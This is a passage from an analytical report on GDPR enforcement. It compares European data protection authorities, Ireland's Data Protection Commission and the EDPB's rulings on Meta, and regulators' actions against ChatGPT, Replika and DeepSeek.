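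Austrian law sets a six-month deadline for such decisions. In noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, founder Max Schrems wrote that he had never seen the Austrian DPA meet it, and that even a complaint about an unlawful cookie banner could take three years. Using court figures, the Austrian law firm E+H counted 108 complaints against the DPA for failure to act in 2025, up from 56 the year before.

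Cross-border cases add further delays because the lead authority has to show its draft decision to the others and answer their objections. In 2025 the authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and adopted 572 final decisions under this procedure. When they cannot agree, the EDPB can settle the dispute with a binding decision, but it adopted none in 2025. The board called this progress in building consensus, though it could also mean that authorities objected less often to drafts they considered weak.

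### What authorities plan and what they do

Sivan-Sevilla studied how DPAs choose to enforce the law and why their choices differ. He interviewed sixteen current and former DPA employees and other experts, and used the interviews to build two scales from 0 to 4.

The first scale measures how widely an authority supervises. It gives a point for each of four practices: accepting complaints from anyone, being required to handle every complaint, investigating on its own initiative, and widening an investigation beyond the original complaint. The second scale measures coercion. An authority scores a point if it fines without offering a second chance, fines without a prior warning, was not lenient with companies when the GDPR was new, or names the companies it investigates. Half points are possible.

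Seventeen national authorities, 55% of those approached, gave complete answers, as did the Hamburg authority. Ireland, Luxembourg, Spain and Italy are not among the eighteen. Ten of the eighteen scored medium or high for both supervision and coercion, but scores varied widely. France scored 4 for supervision and 2 for coercion, Sweden 1 and 3, and the Czech Republic 3 and 0.

For fifteen of the authorities, Sivan-Sevilla could compare these answers with their record in 2019 and 2020. He calculated investigations as a share of complaints, and fines as a share of all enforcement measures, which also include warnings, reprimands, orders and bans. The answers hardly match the record. The Czech authority described one of the gentlest approaches in Europe, yet 83% of its measures were fines, while Romania's described one of the toughest and fines made up 9% of its measures.

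For the fifteen authorities in his data, the correlation between the coercion score and the share of measures that were fines is about −0.04, and the correlation between the supervision score and the share of complaints investigated is almost exactly zero. On this evidence, how an authority described its own approach did not predict what it did. This matters for claims about agency culture, since a questionnaire is one of the easiest ways to measure it. The two Czech results may still be compatible. If an authority gives almost everyone a second chance, only stubborn companies will reach a formal measure, and most of those will be fined.

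To look for explanations, Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher first scores each authority from 0 to 1 on how well it fits a category, such as having many technical experts. An authority with fewer than two experts scores near 0, one with six scores in the middle, and one with more than twelve scores near 1. A program then searches for combinations of conditions that nearly always accompany the outcome.

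Sivan-Sevilla examined combinations of four conditions: the number of technical experts, whether the authority thought its resources sufficient, how often newspapers wrote about data protection, and whether the authority's budget depended on the fines it collected. The main test of a combination is its consistency. To calculate this, he took the smaller of each authority's scores for the combination and the outcome, added these up, and divided by the sum of the combination scores. For example, if three authorities score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for the combination, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for wide supervision, consistency is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 1.6, or about 0.94. He accepted combinations that reached at least 0.8.

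Two opposite combinations led to plans for wide supervision, each with a consistency of 0.90. France, Poland and the United Kingdom had many experts and enough money. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had few experts and too little money, but still planned to supervise widely. Resources were not necessary for an ambitious plan but mattered more for carrying it out, since four of those five authorities (all but Slovakia) acted very differently from their plans. No combination explained coercion, the closest of the study's measures to what most people mean by a strict regulator.

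Sivan-Sevilla presents the study as exploratory and does not claim to identify causes. Officials reported on their own agencies, he had to choose the thresholds, and the snapshot dates from the GDPR's first years.

### Money and staff as a rival explanation

DPAs most often mention resources, which do differ between them. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, reports that the European Commission's first review of the GDPR, in 2020, found a large rise in the authorities' workload and discrepancies in their staff, technology and money. If resources explained strictness, well-staffed authorities should investigate and sanction more.

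In Sivan-Sevilla's data, an authority's workload is weakly linked to the share of complaints it investigates. He measured workload by dividing each authority's staff by its complaints. The correlation was 0.168, so workload accounts for about 3% of the variation. The Czech Republic and Slovenia each had about 25 complaints per employee, but the Czech authority opened investigations equal to 3% of its complaints and the Slovenian one 100%, although Slovenia's figure includes investigations that nobody had complained about. France had more complaints per employee than Sweden, yet it investigated about half of them, while Sweden investigated under 1%.

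The authorities' own view of their budgets is no better as a predictor. On average, fines made up 21% of enforcement measures at the eight authorities that thought they had enough resources and 48% at the seven that thought they had too little. The two groups opened investigations at about the same rate. One possible reason for the difference in fines is that an authority short of resources saves its formal powers for cases that deserve a fine.

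Noyb points out that the Dutch DPA's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 the authority had almost €37 million to spend and imposed just under €2 million in fines. Noyb concludes that data protection authorities lack political will. The figures don't rule out a delayed effect, though, because new staff need training and cases take years. In 2025, for example, the Dutch DPA fined a credit reference agency €2.7 million after the company had objected to an initial decision from December 2023.

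Resources still explain some of the differences in enforcement. The Dutch and Romanian authorities had by far the heaviest workloads in Sivan-Sevilla's sample, at roughly 140 and 200 complaints per employee, and both investigated few complaints. A staff shortage could also plausibly explain the Austrian delays. It less convincingly explains choosing a reprimand over a fine, because most of the work is already done once an investigation is complete.

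An authority's source of funding may affect its enforcement more than the size of its budget. Three of the fifteen authorities, in Bulgaria, Slovakia and Hamburg, reported that their budgets depended partly on the fines they collected. The same three were the only ones that both investigated a large share of complaints and often chose to fine. Two groups of three drawn at random from fifteen would match about once in 455 draws. With so few authorities, another shared feature could be responsible, and Sivan-Sevilla's analysis singles out only Bulgaria for a gap between lenient plans and strict enforcement. But the pattern fits the multitask theory, in which officials put more effort into a task when the reward for it rises. The funding arrangement is also a reason for caution in praising these authorities, since an agency funded partly by fines has an incentive to punish trivial breaches.

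### Legal tradition, leadership and independence

National legal tradition is the oldest explanation for these differences. Scholars of European administration often group countries into Scandinavian, Germanic, Napoleonic and Anglo-American families and expect each family to enforce EU law in its own way. The 2025 fines fit this expectation in one region. The five Nordic countries issued ten fines in total, fewer than Cyprus alone.

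Elsewhere, even close neighbours differ widely in how many fines they issue. Spain issued 324 and Portugal two. The Czech Republic and Slovakia were one country until the end of 1992 and started with the same legal system, but Slovakia now issues more than a hundred times as many fines. The Nordic authorities issue few fines, but a shared preference for persuasion may not be the reason, since the Swedish and Icelandic authorities described themselves to Sivan-Sevilla as highly coercive.

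Leadership is harder to test because each authority has only one head at a time. Sivan-Sevilla cites Righettini's 2011 comparison of the French and Italian authorities, which found that leaders played a decisive part in changing what the two agencies worked on, despite different national legal traditions. That study predates the GDPR and covers only two agencies. A stronger test would follow one authority through a change of head while the law stayed the same and the budget stayed similar. A sudden change in fines would suggest that the leader influences enforcement, while a steady rate would suggest that staff or outside pressure matters more.

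Formal independence explains little of the difference in enforcement, because the GDPR guarantees it to every data protection authority (DPA). Practical independence can still vary in ways that a comparison of legal texts would miss. Some DPAs control their budget entirely, while others need outside approval, and a government could discourage an authority from enforcing the law by underfunding it.

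### Adviser, ombudsman or police officer

DPAs also differ in whether their officials see themselves mainly as advisers who try to prevent violations by explaining the law to companies, ombudsmen who try to settle each person's complaint, or police who look for offenders and punish them. The GDPR gives DPAs all three roles without ranking them, and DPAs' own plans rarely rank them clearly either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights into the future of data protection enforcement* compares DPA strategy papers, which list guidance, awareness campaigns, corrective measures and enforcement together.

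These roles affect how to interpret enforcement statistics. Suppose a shop ignores a customer's request to delete her data, she complains, and the shop deletes it after a phone call from the DPA. An ombudsman would call this a success. noyb's analysis would count it as a case that ended without a fine, and noyb describes settlement as one way long-running cases disappear. A low rate of fines may therefore mean that a DPA's officials solve problems quietly, that they avoid conflict, or some of both. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether companies broke the law again.

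The United Kingdom provides the best evidence that a regulator's view of its job affects enforcement. It kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, and its Information Commissioner has since been able to act against large foreign companies without waiting for a lead authority in another country. Yet *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*, a trade-press report from Decision Marketing, puts British fines since 2018 at just £65 million. A lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason. In Sivan-Sevilla's survey, the British authority said it had enough resources, and it had 22 technical experts, second only to France. It also scored only 1 out of 4 for coercion.

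DLA Piper describes the British approach to enforcement as "less is best". In 2025 the Commissioner welcomed a scheme by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that makes users choose between paying a subscription and accepting targeted advertising. The EDPB had set a very high legal bar for such schemes. Britain's enforcement record is therefore consistent with its plan, and both seem to come from a deliberate preference for persuasion. Even so, in October 2025 the Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a data breach.

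### How much the type of agency can predict

The British, Slovak and French authorities are all DPAs with nearly the same law and the same written mission. A company that knew only that its regulator was a DPA could not tell whether to expect advice, a fine of a few hundred euros or one of several million. Agencies of the same type can vary this much, so a forecast that an AI law will be strict because a privacy authority enforces it, or lenient because a telecoms regulator does, needs evidence about that particular agency.

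Data protection authorities (DPAs) might differ greatly from one another and still be stricter, on average, than telecoms regulators, so the variation among them does not prove that an agency's type is irrelevant. Testing whether type matters requires cases in which both kinds of agency faced similar breaches, and GDPR statistics cover only DPAs. Type may also influence which breaches an agency notices more than how hard it punishes them, as Wilson's account of agency culture suggests. DPAs do have low fining rates in common, with no country in noyb's analysis fining in more than 7% of its cases. If that caution comes from the type of agency, it would count against the common expectation that privacy authorities will be stricter than other regulators.

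Research on DPAs and AI has so far dealt more with their suitability than with their strictness. *What should be the role of DPAs in enforcing the EU AI Act?* is Mazur's summary of a study with Novelli and Choińska on how the AI Act involves DPAs, how active they have been on AI, and how lawmakers could involve them better. Mazur concludes that DPAs are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems, and that most have already enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decisions. This is a good argument that DPAs know the subject, but it is little evidence of how strict they would be, because an authority can gain experience by giving advice as well as by issuing fines.

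Zhou (2025) expects the AI Act to have problems similar to the GDPR's, where reliance on national authorities led to inconsistent application, inefficient enforcement and weak deterrence. The AI Act also relies heavily on national authorities, although the AI Office may reduce these problems for general-purpose models by acting as a single supervisor. Elsewhere, the AI Act starts with less uniformity than the GDPR did because governments were free to appoint different kinds of agency. Any differences between privacy, telecoms and product-safety regulators will add to the existing differences in habits, workload and funding among DPAs.

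## Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority for large technology companies

Statistics on fines compare authorities that handled different cases. Ireland's record allows a closer comparison, because other European data protection authorities read the Irish regulator's draft decisions on the largest technology companies and can object to them. The Irish regulator and its counterparts work from the same case file, the same law and the same written mission.

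The Irish regulator is the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the cases against Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and others.

### How a cross-border case proceeds

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, a company's main establishment determines its lead authority. This is normally the office that houses its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides how and why the company uses personal data. A user in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority about a company whose main establishment is in Ireland, but the investigation takes place in Ireland. *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes three complaints that noyb filed in 2018 about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on behalf of people in Belgium, Germany and Austria, all of which went to Dublin.

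Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other DPAs concerned. They have four weeks to object, and any that do must explain what is wrong with the draft and why it matters for people's rights. If nobody objects in time, the draft binds them all, including any authority that wanted a harsher decision. If an authority objects, the lead authority can revise the draft or refuse to.

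If the lead authority refuses to follow another authority's objection to its draft decision, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board under Article 65 of the GDPR. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can extend this by a month in a complex case. If it still has not decided, it has two more weeks to do so by simple majority. Its ruling binds the lead authority, which then issues the final decision and sets the exact fine.

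The lead authority has the most power at the start, because the others cannot object until it produces a draft. The timeline in the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), on what WhatsApp told people about its use of their data, is an example. The DPC opened its inquiry on 10 December 2018 and circulated a draft on 24 December 2020, about three-quarters of the way through a 32-month process. Talks with the objecting authorities then took five months, the Board ruled in eight weeks, and the DPC adopted its final decision on 20 August 2021.

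The lead authority also decides what to investigate, and the Board can judge only what is in the case file. In the cases on Facebook's and Instagram's advertising, the complainants said that Meta used sensitive data, a category that includes health and political opinions, but the DPC did not investigate this. The Board therefore lacked the evidence to say whether Meta had broken the rules on such data, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). Although the Board could raise a fine within weeks, only the DPC could carry out the missing investigation.

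Article 66 allows a DPA, in exceptional circumstances, to impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. The DPA can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, made by simple majority within two weeks. Hamburg's authority used Article 66 in 2021 to try to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data, but the Board did not accept that the matter was urgent and ordered no final measures.

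Norway's DPA succeeded in getting an urgent decision from the European Data Protection Board. In July 2023 it temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their online behaviour without their consent, and in late October the Board told Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. This took less than four months, whereas the 2018 complaints about the same kind of advertising had taken more than four and a half years. Urgent decisions remain rare, and the Board adopted none in 2024 or 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

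### What Ireland proposed and what it imposed

Board rulings and Irish announcements record what the DPC first proposed. The table compares this with the final sanction in five cases.

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final sanction | Final fine compared with top of draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users and non-users (2021) | €30–50m | €225m | 4.5 times |
| Instagram, children's data (2022) | A wide range of fines | €405m | Equal |
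| Facebook, advertising (December 2022) | €28–36m | €210m | 5.8 times |
| Instagram, advertising (December 2022) | Up to €23m | €180m | 7.8 times |
| Facebook, transfers to the United States (2023) | Suspension of transfers, no fine | Suspension, €1.2bn fine and an order to stop unlawful storage in the US | No fine in draft |

Leaving out the case on children's data, Ireland's drafts proposed fines of at most €109 million in total, and the final fines in the same cases came to €1.815 billion. The DPC imposed the higher amounts because other authorities insisted on them, and the increase accounts for more than two-fifths of all its fines up to the end of 2025. The record fines that the DPC's defenders cite are therefore partly the result of the Board overruling it.

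In the WhatsApp dispute, the DPC proposed a low range of fines even though it agreed that the breach was serious. WhatsApp had given its users only 59% of the information the law requires, and had given none to non-users whose phone numbers it processed. About 451 million people were affected, so the top of the range came to roughly 11 cents per person. Germany's federal authority called such a fine "hardly noticeable" for a group of Facebook's size and wanted one that cost it at least several percent of its annual profit.

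The DPC replied that a company's turnover sets the maximum fine, and that factors such as the seriousness of the breach determine the amount within that limit. It also saw no duty to consider the company's profit margin. The DPC had based the fine on the most serious of several linked breaches, and the Board told it to count the others too. WhatsApp seems to have expected a larger fine than the draft proposed. It had set aside €77.5 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in Line for Fine as Data Watchdogs Resolve Dispute*, although that sum may have covered more than one investigation.

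In the advertising cases, the gap came partly from a disagreement about the law. When the GDPR took effect, Meta stopped relying on users' consent for most of its data use and claimed that it needed the data to perform its contract with them. The DPC accepted this in principle, writing in its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* that personalised advertising was "central to the bargain" between users and the company. The Board rejected the argument and so found an additional breach, which led to a further fine. But it also found the proposed fines too low for the breaches the DPC had itself established.

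The transfers case fits the idea of a lenient regulator less well. The DPC concluded that Meta was illegally sending Europeans' data to the United States and proposed to stop the transfers. Every other authority agreed. Only four of the 47 concerned also wanted a fine, which the DPC considered disproportionate (Data Protection Commission, 2023). Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not transfer data, so the suspension could have hurt the company more than any fine. A new EU–US agreement on data transfers took effect in July 2023, before Meta's deadline for complying.

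The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) told Ireland to start calculating Meta's fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). Meta's 2022 revenue of about $117 billion put the maximum near €4.4 billion. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, a little over a quarter of the maximum and close to the lower end of the range.

The case on children's data suggests the opposite. Other authorities got Ireland to choose the highest penalty in its own range, according to Global Data Review's *European regulators tipped the scales in Irish Instagram fine* (2022), but the DPC had already proposed a fine of that size. The Board found an additional breach because Meta had no valid legal ground for publishing the email addresses and phone numbers of children with business accounts.

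### How many authorities disagreed

The DPC stresses how few authorities object. Ten of 47 objected over Meta's legal ground for advertising, and one of them later withdrew its objection in the Facebook case. The Journal (2021) reported that eight objected in the WhatsApp case and that the others left most of the Irish findings uncontested.

However, the number of objections understates how many authorities disagreed with Ireland. When the Facebook advertising case reached the Board, 25 of its 28 EU members voted for the binding decision, one voted against and two abstained, according to minutes published by the EDPB (2023), so many authorities that had not objected were willing to overrule Ireland. Writing an objection takes staff and legal argument, and an authority that knows others are preparing one has little reason to write its own.

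The Board has settled nine disputes over draft decisions under Article 65. Eight concerned Irish drafts, and the other concerned a French case against the hotel group Accor. Ireland would probably top this list under any regulator, since it leads more cases against large platforms than any other country. The direction of the rulings is better evidence than their number, because in the five cases in the table, whenever the final fine exceeded the draft, the Board also found fault with Ireland's reasoning.

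### Ireland's lawsuit against the Board

In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board ordered the DPC to open new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data lawfully. The DPC refused, calling the order a possible overreach, and asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The DPC argued that the Board does not supervise national authorities as a court would, and that the Board cannot direct an independent regulator to carry out an open-ended investigation.

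The General Court dismissed the case on 29 January 2025 and ordered the DPC to pay the Board's legal costs. It held that the Board can require a lead authority to investigate further and write a new draft if it disagrees with the authority's analysis, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025). The DPC had argued that only national courts could review the scope of an investigation. The judges answered that a body supervising independent regulators must be independent, and that the Board, made up of those regulators and the EU's data protection supervisor, meets this condition.

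The DPC had also warned that such orders would undermine the single lead authority system. The court replied that lawmakers never meant that system to take precedence over protecting people's data, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft noted. The DPC had a little over two months to appeal to the Court of Justice. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a review of the year's rulings, mentions an appeal in another data protection case but none in this one.

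The judgment weakens a lead authority's control over the scope of an investigation but does little to prevent delay, because the Board can order a wider investigation only after it receives a first draft decision. In this case, the order came more than four years after the complaints, and the lawsuit added another two years.

### The critics' counts and the DPC's replies

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, found in 2021 that Ireland had produced draft decisions in only four of the 164 major cross-border cases it led, leaving 98% unresolved. In March 2021, the European Parliament complained that the DPC closed most cases with a settlement and had not produced drafts in cases dating from 2018. Two months later, Parliament voted 541 to one, with 151 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR.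 Max Schrems of noyb, whose complaint led to the €1.2 billion fine, said the fine had taken ten years of litigation against the Irish regulator, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta hit with record 1.2-billion-euro fine over EU data rules* (2023).

The DPC counts differently because it includes every cross-border complaint from an individual. It concluded 208 of these complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. It resolved 163 of them amicably and took a formal decision in only six, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026).

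Both counts can be right. A settlement may fully satisfy someone who only wants a copy of their own data, but settling a complaint that a platform's whole business model is illegal leaves that model in place for everyone else. The ICCL's figure is therefore more relevant to how strict the DPC is with the largest companies, although it came only three years after the GDPR took effect, when many large cases were still new. By 2023 the DPC had finished several of them.

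The DPC's other main reply is that large companies challenge almost every big fine in court, and a decision with a procedural flaw may collapse. In the WhatsApp case, Italy wanted the DPC to treat the breach as more than negligent. The DPC answered that relying on the older investigation Italy had cited would add an "unnecessary element of risk" if the company sued in Ireland. This caution is reasonable in principle, but it can justify any mild decision, because no one can see whether a stronger one would have survived a challenge.

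### Possible causes

A shortage of staff or money can explain delay better than it can explain low fines, since proposing €225 million takes no more work than proposing €50 million. The DPC's caseload is heavy. It reports that it received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. At the end of 2025 it had 87 formal inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. Its budget roughly doubled between 2018 and 2022, from about €12 million to €23 million, but the fines it proposed in the Facebook and WhatsApp cases were still far below what its peers wanted.

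Irish procedure also slows cases down, though it does not set the size of the fines the DPC proposes. The DPC had one official investigate WhatsApp and another decide whether the company had broken the law, and WhatsApp made five sets of written submissions. In the transfers case, Ireland's High Court stopped the inquiry until May 2021 while it heard related lawsuits. Until recently, the DPC could also issue a reprimand only after a formal inquiry, according to William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year*. For a small breach, officials had to choose between a quiet settlement and a long procedure.

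Ireland's dependence on the companies could explain both delay and leniency. Technology firms base themselves there partly for its tax rules, and in recent years ten corporate groups, mostly American, have paid more than half of the country's corporation tax. The government also funds the DPC and appoints its commissioners. But Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the companies or the government steered particular decisions, and nobody has produced it for the cases in the table. The DPC also proposed suspending Facebook's data transfers, which is hard to reconcile with protecting a large taxpayer. Luxembourg, which competes for the same kind of company, imposed its very large fine on Amazon without a Board ruling.

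A culture of engagement best fits the pattern of low fines. The DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025 and issued ten final decisions. Officials who deal with companies mainly through discussion may come to describe a business as its managers do, a process Kwak calls cultural capture. Ireland's view that personalised advertising was part of what Facebook's users had signed up for was close to Meta's own, but it could equally have been an honest reading of contract law. Most DPAs did not object to it in writing, and the law was unsettled until the Board ruled. The DPC's decisions are consistent with a habit of seeing the company's side, but they are also the main evidence for that habit, so using it to explain them is the circular reasoning that Howard-Grenville and colleagues warned about.

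The DPC has since become stricter. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and neither case needed a Board ruling. New leadership is probably not the whole cause, because the change began before Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland replaced Helen Dixon in February 2024. Dixon had run the DPC since 2014, and Sunderland had been one of her deputies. The Board's rulings had by then set a benchmark for fines for serious breaches, and the DPC could expect to be publicly overruled again if it proposed much less. Its written mission stayed the same throughout, which suggests that outside review matters at least as much as mission.

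### A commissioner who had worked for Meta

In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as the third commissioner, for a five-year term from 13 October. Sweeney worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, including as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and later in a similar role for WhatsApp, and was then head of communications at the payments company Stripe. PYMNTS (2025) reported that more than 40 non-profit organisations wrote to the EU's justice commissioner to express "extreme concern".

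The ICCL filed a formal complaint with the European Commission later in October, arguing that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality" and that Ireland's selection process had not ensured this, according to The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*. Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported that a rival candidate had also complained, because one member of the interview panel had worked as a lawyer for large technology companies.

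Ireland's justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment. According to RTÉ, the European Commission replied that commissioners must have the right qualifications and experience, but that it takes no part in national appointments and has no power to act on them. A former colleague of Sweeney's argued in the Irish Examiner that someone who knows Meta from the inside could be a powerful asset to the regulator.

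Both views are plausible. Inside knowledge reduces companies' information advantage over officials, which Laffont and Tirole treat as a source of industry influence. But officials with that knowledge may also have friends in the industry and share its outlook. Sweeney's appointment can't explain the low fines Ireland proposed between 2020 and 2022, years before it. Future cases against Meta, and whether Sweeney takes part in them, will be a useful test. The only large fine since the appointment was against Google, and all three commissioners made that decision.

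### Larger fines, slow payment and new deadlines

On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of people's location data. Google had not given users clear information about this use, had kept some of the data too long and had lacked a valid legal basis for some of the use. The DPC had opened the inquiry in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups that dated back to 2018. The fine came more than six years after the period it covers, May 2018 to February 2020. It was far larger than the €450,000 fine the DPC gave Twitter in 2020, after other authorities had called its original proposal too low, but the DPC's speed has not improved in the same way.

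Fines also take years to collect, and an Irish court must confirm each one before the company has to pay. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines, or less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The DPC is also reconsidering its ban on TikTok's transfers of data to China after a court ruling in the company's case, as The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported in June. LinkedIn is also appealing against its fine.

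Court rulings may also change the comparison between Ireland and its peers. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that WhatsApp can challenge the Board's 2021 ruling directly, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the ruling was right. The judgment also revived Meta's challenge to the €1.2 billion fine, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*. If the General Court finds that the Board demanded too much, part of the gap in the table would reflect the Board's severity rather than Ireland's leniency.

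EU lawmakers have tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedures and deadlines. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains. The 53 cross-border inquiries Ireland had open at the end of 2025 therefore stay under the old procedure.

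The new rules give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Ireland's draft on WhatsApp took just over 24 months and would have met only the longer deadline. The Google inquiry, which took more than six and a half years from start to finish, would almost certainly have missed both. A fixed deadline should make it easier for complainants to take a slow authority to court, although they would have to sue in that authority's country.

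The bottleneck remains because Ireland will still open the case, define its scope and write the first draft. EUbusiness noted that the European Commission's original proposal left the roles of the lead authority, the other DPAs and the Board unchanged. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has already ended the breach, unless the complainant objects, as Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement* describes. This would shorten many cases, but it would also let a company avoid a decision on its past conduct by changing its product in time.

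## How different regulators treated the same AI products

In the Irish cases, privacy authorities disagreed about a shared file. Several AI products allow a wider comparison, because privacy authorities and other regulators in different countries dealt with the same product at about the same time. If an agency's type predicted its strictness, the privacy authorities should have reacted similarly to one another and differently from communications regulators or prosecutors.

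### What the comparison holds constant

The method compares how soon different regulators acted on the same product and company conduct, what each one did, and how much of its action survived in court. Speed is the number of days from the start of the conduct, usually a product's launch, to the regulator's first formal public step. That step may be a nationwide ban or just the opening of an investigation, so the number of days means little unless the reader also knows what the step was.

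Jurisdiction is the hardest factor to hold constant when comparing regulators. A regulator without the power to act will look lenient, and a company can take that power away from most European DPAs by setting up its main EU office in one country. Complaints also differ. France's DPA received at least five about ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), while Italy's acted on news reports. Political pressure varies as well. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce platform law less, pressure that an authority investigating a small chatbot company would hardly feel.

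Regulators also react to one another. Once OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to return to Italy, authorities elsewhere were assessing an improved product and had less reason to ban it. Products often become famous test cases because a regulator acted against them early, so the sample contains more strict action than a random one would. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agencies of the same type differ, but weaker evidence of why they do.

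### ChatGPT and Replika

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. These dates come from the court judgment on OpenAI's later appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered several measures in return. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check.

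On 2 November 2024, nineteen months after the ban, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about it, had not checked users' ages and had not reported the breach to the Garante. It also found that OpenAI had never run the publicity campaign the Garante ordered in 2023.

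DPAs in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own ChatGPT cases in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views". The Cross-Border Data Forum article recalls an official from another DPA announcing, soon after the Italian fine, that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published soon. By March 2026, no DPA other than Italy's had published one.

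European regulators probably differed in how they treated OpenAI mainly because the company gained an EU establishment in Ireland while their investigations were open. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as that establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. Other authorities then sent it their files. Italy's Garante sent only some of its material, arguing that Ireland should handle the continuing breaches but that Italy could still punish those that had ended before February 2024.

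The Rome court rejected this and annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority when a company gains a main establishment, unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The judge held that Italy's distinction had no basis in law and would force a court to settle how long a breach had lasted before it knew which authority could rule on it. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) argues that a defeat on jurisdiction is in practice a defeat on the merits. The Garante has since taken the decision off its website, which it says is temporary.

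By the judge's reasoning, the Garante would have kept the case if it had finished before 15 February 2024. That was 322 days after the ban, but the Garante opened formal proceedings only 20 days before the deadline. The court overturned the fine because of this delay. It did not rule on the quick ban, and it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024.

Italy had already taken similar action against Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante opened that case on its own initiative after press reports and blocked the app on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it banned ChatGPT. It announced a €5 million fine in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. The authority found that on the day of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate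 privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although the company said it excluded minors.

The age check that Luka later added was still deficient in 2025, after two years of Italian scrutiny. The Garante opened a further investigation into how Luka trained the underlying model. Luka's appeal against the fine was pending when the Garante announced it.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its free chatbot app spread quickly around the world. The Garante asked the company what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante banned the service on 30 January. DeepSeek had no EU office, so the Garante did not have to defer to a lead authority. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in June 2025 that several other European DPAs had opened investigations. The Italian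 ban was still in force in March 2026.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, also a privacy authority, took 26 days to act and chose a narrower measure. It had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores from 15 February 2025, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. DeepSeek cooperated. In April the Commission reported that the company had sent Korean users' data to firms in China and the United States without the users' consent. New downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

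The Italian and South Korean authorities had similar missions and reacted within about two weeks of each other. The product left the market in Italy but returned in altered form in South Korea, and the company's willingness to cooperate seems to account for much of the difference.

### Training on public posts: Meta and X

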